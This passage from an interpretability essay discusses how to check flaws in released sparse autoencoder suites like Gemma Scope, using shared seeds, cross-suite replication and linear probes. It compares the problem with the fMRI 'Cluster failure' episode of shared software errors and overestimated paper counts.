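Sharing would also reduce the compute needed for this check. If forty teams each train five copies, that takes 200 runs, but one group could train five copies of a popular file and release them. Gemma Scope 2 includes a few extra seeds, and providing them for the files that most people load by default would probably help more users than adding new widths.

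Repeating a study on a second suite takes less computation than retraining the dictionary, but the result is harder to interpret. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope were trained on different language models, so a result that fails on Llama Scope may fail because of Llama rather than the dictionary. If a result holds on both, that is useful evidence that it didn't come from a flaw in one suite's files or training recipe, but a flaw in the method itself, such as absorption, could still have produced it.

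Linear probes need the least computation and can expose flaws at every level, but they require labelled examples. Smith and colleagues used 4,046 training examples to detect harmful requests, many of them with jailbreaks added, although a simpler concept may need far fewer. A probe also detects only the concept its labels define. Someone using an SAE to discover concepts nobody has thought of has no labels to start with, but can collect them once the SAE has suggested a concept.

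It is often unclear which level a flaw belongs to, and Smith and colleagues say that fundamental problems with SAEs are extremely hard to tell apart from fixable ones. A researcher with a labeled concept should therefore usually start with the probe. Retraining with new seeds and recipes can help locate the cause if the probe and the latent disagree, but it may be unnecessary if they agree.

### A precedent from brain imaging

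Shared tools have caused shared errors before. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks brain activity in thousands of small volumes called voxels. Researchers often look for clusters of neighbouring voxels that respond to a task, and most rely on one of a few software packages to decide whether a cluster is larger than expected by chance.

*Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016) tested three of these packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI, by running 3 million group analyses on resting scans of 499 healthy people as if the people had been doing tasks. Any significant cluster was therefore a false positive, and about 5 percent of analyses should have had one. The actual rate was 50 percent or more with a lenient threshold for deciding which voxels may form a cluster (p = 0.01), and much closer to 5 percent with a stricter one (p = 0.001).

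The packages had different makers but shared two false assumptions. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018), by the same team, explains that the software assumed that the correlation between voxels fades with distance along a bell curve, and that the scans are equally smooth everywhere in the brain. Real correlations extend further, and smoothness varies. In the terms used for SAEs, this was closer to a recipe flaw than to a file flaw, and switching between packages would not have removed it. AFNI also had its own bug, which went unfixed for 15 years, according to The Register (2016).

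A permutation test, which reshuffles the data instead of relying on those assumptions, gave correct rates when it compared two groups. But it sometimes failed when it tested a single group, because signals from veins and other artifacts appeared in the same place in many people. Eklund and colleagues eventually corrected this by cleaning the scans and testing for both increases and decreases. Independent methods, including linear probes, therefore need their own validation.

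*Cluster failure* said that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the whole literature. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (NISOx blog, 2016), Nichols says he regrets that number and estimates a better one. He multiplied 40,000 papers by the shares that contained data (80 percent), corrected for multiple tests (59 percent), used clusters (79 percent) and used the lenient threshold (24 percent), which left about 3,500. The journal at first declined to print a correction but later agreed. In 2018 the team put the number at about 2,500 of 23,000 studies.

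According to BrainFacts' *Are fMRI data analysis methods reliable*, the headline error rate of 70 percent came from settings that few studies use, and 10 to 20 percent was more typical for common tests of a single group.

To estimate how many papers an SAE flaw affects, one would similarly need to know how many papers use a given suite, how many of those load a file with the flaw, and how many of those make a claim that the flaw could change. None of these numbers is known, so using a count of papers that mention Gemma Scope as the estimate would repeat the mistake behind the 40,000 figure.

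The fMRI figures also show how much defaults influence researchers' choices. In a sample of 480 studies that Nichols used, 78 percent of those that used FSL set a threshold of 0.01 or more lenient, compared with 9 percent of those that used SPM. FSL's default threshold was lenient. A list of canonical SAE files could likewise lead many studies to share a flaw, but auditors can also use the list to decide which files to test first.

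The field took more than twenty years to find the problem, as a comment from Stanford points out, and researchers could run the test only because others had made their scans public. Open weights have already allowed much faster audits of SAEs. For example, Chanin and colleagues reported absorption in Gemma Scope the year it was released.

Even an affected fMRI study was not necessarily wrong. Eklund and colleagues recommend great scepticism toward clusters that barely pass the significance threshold, but large clusters with very low p-values might hold up under a better analysis. Studies built on a released dictionary call for similar judgement. If steering triples how often a model writes in Chinese, that result could hold up even if the direction is slightly wrong, whereas a difference of two percentage points between two models' shares of code latents might disappear if the dictionaries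 were retrained with a new seed.
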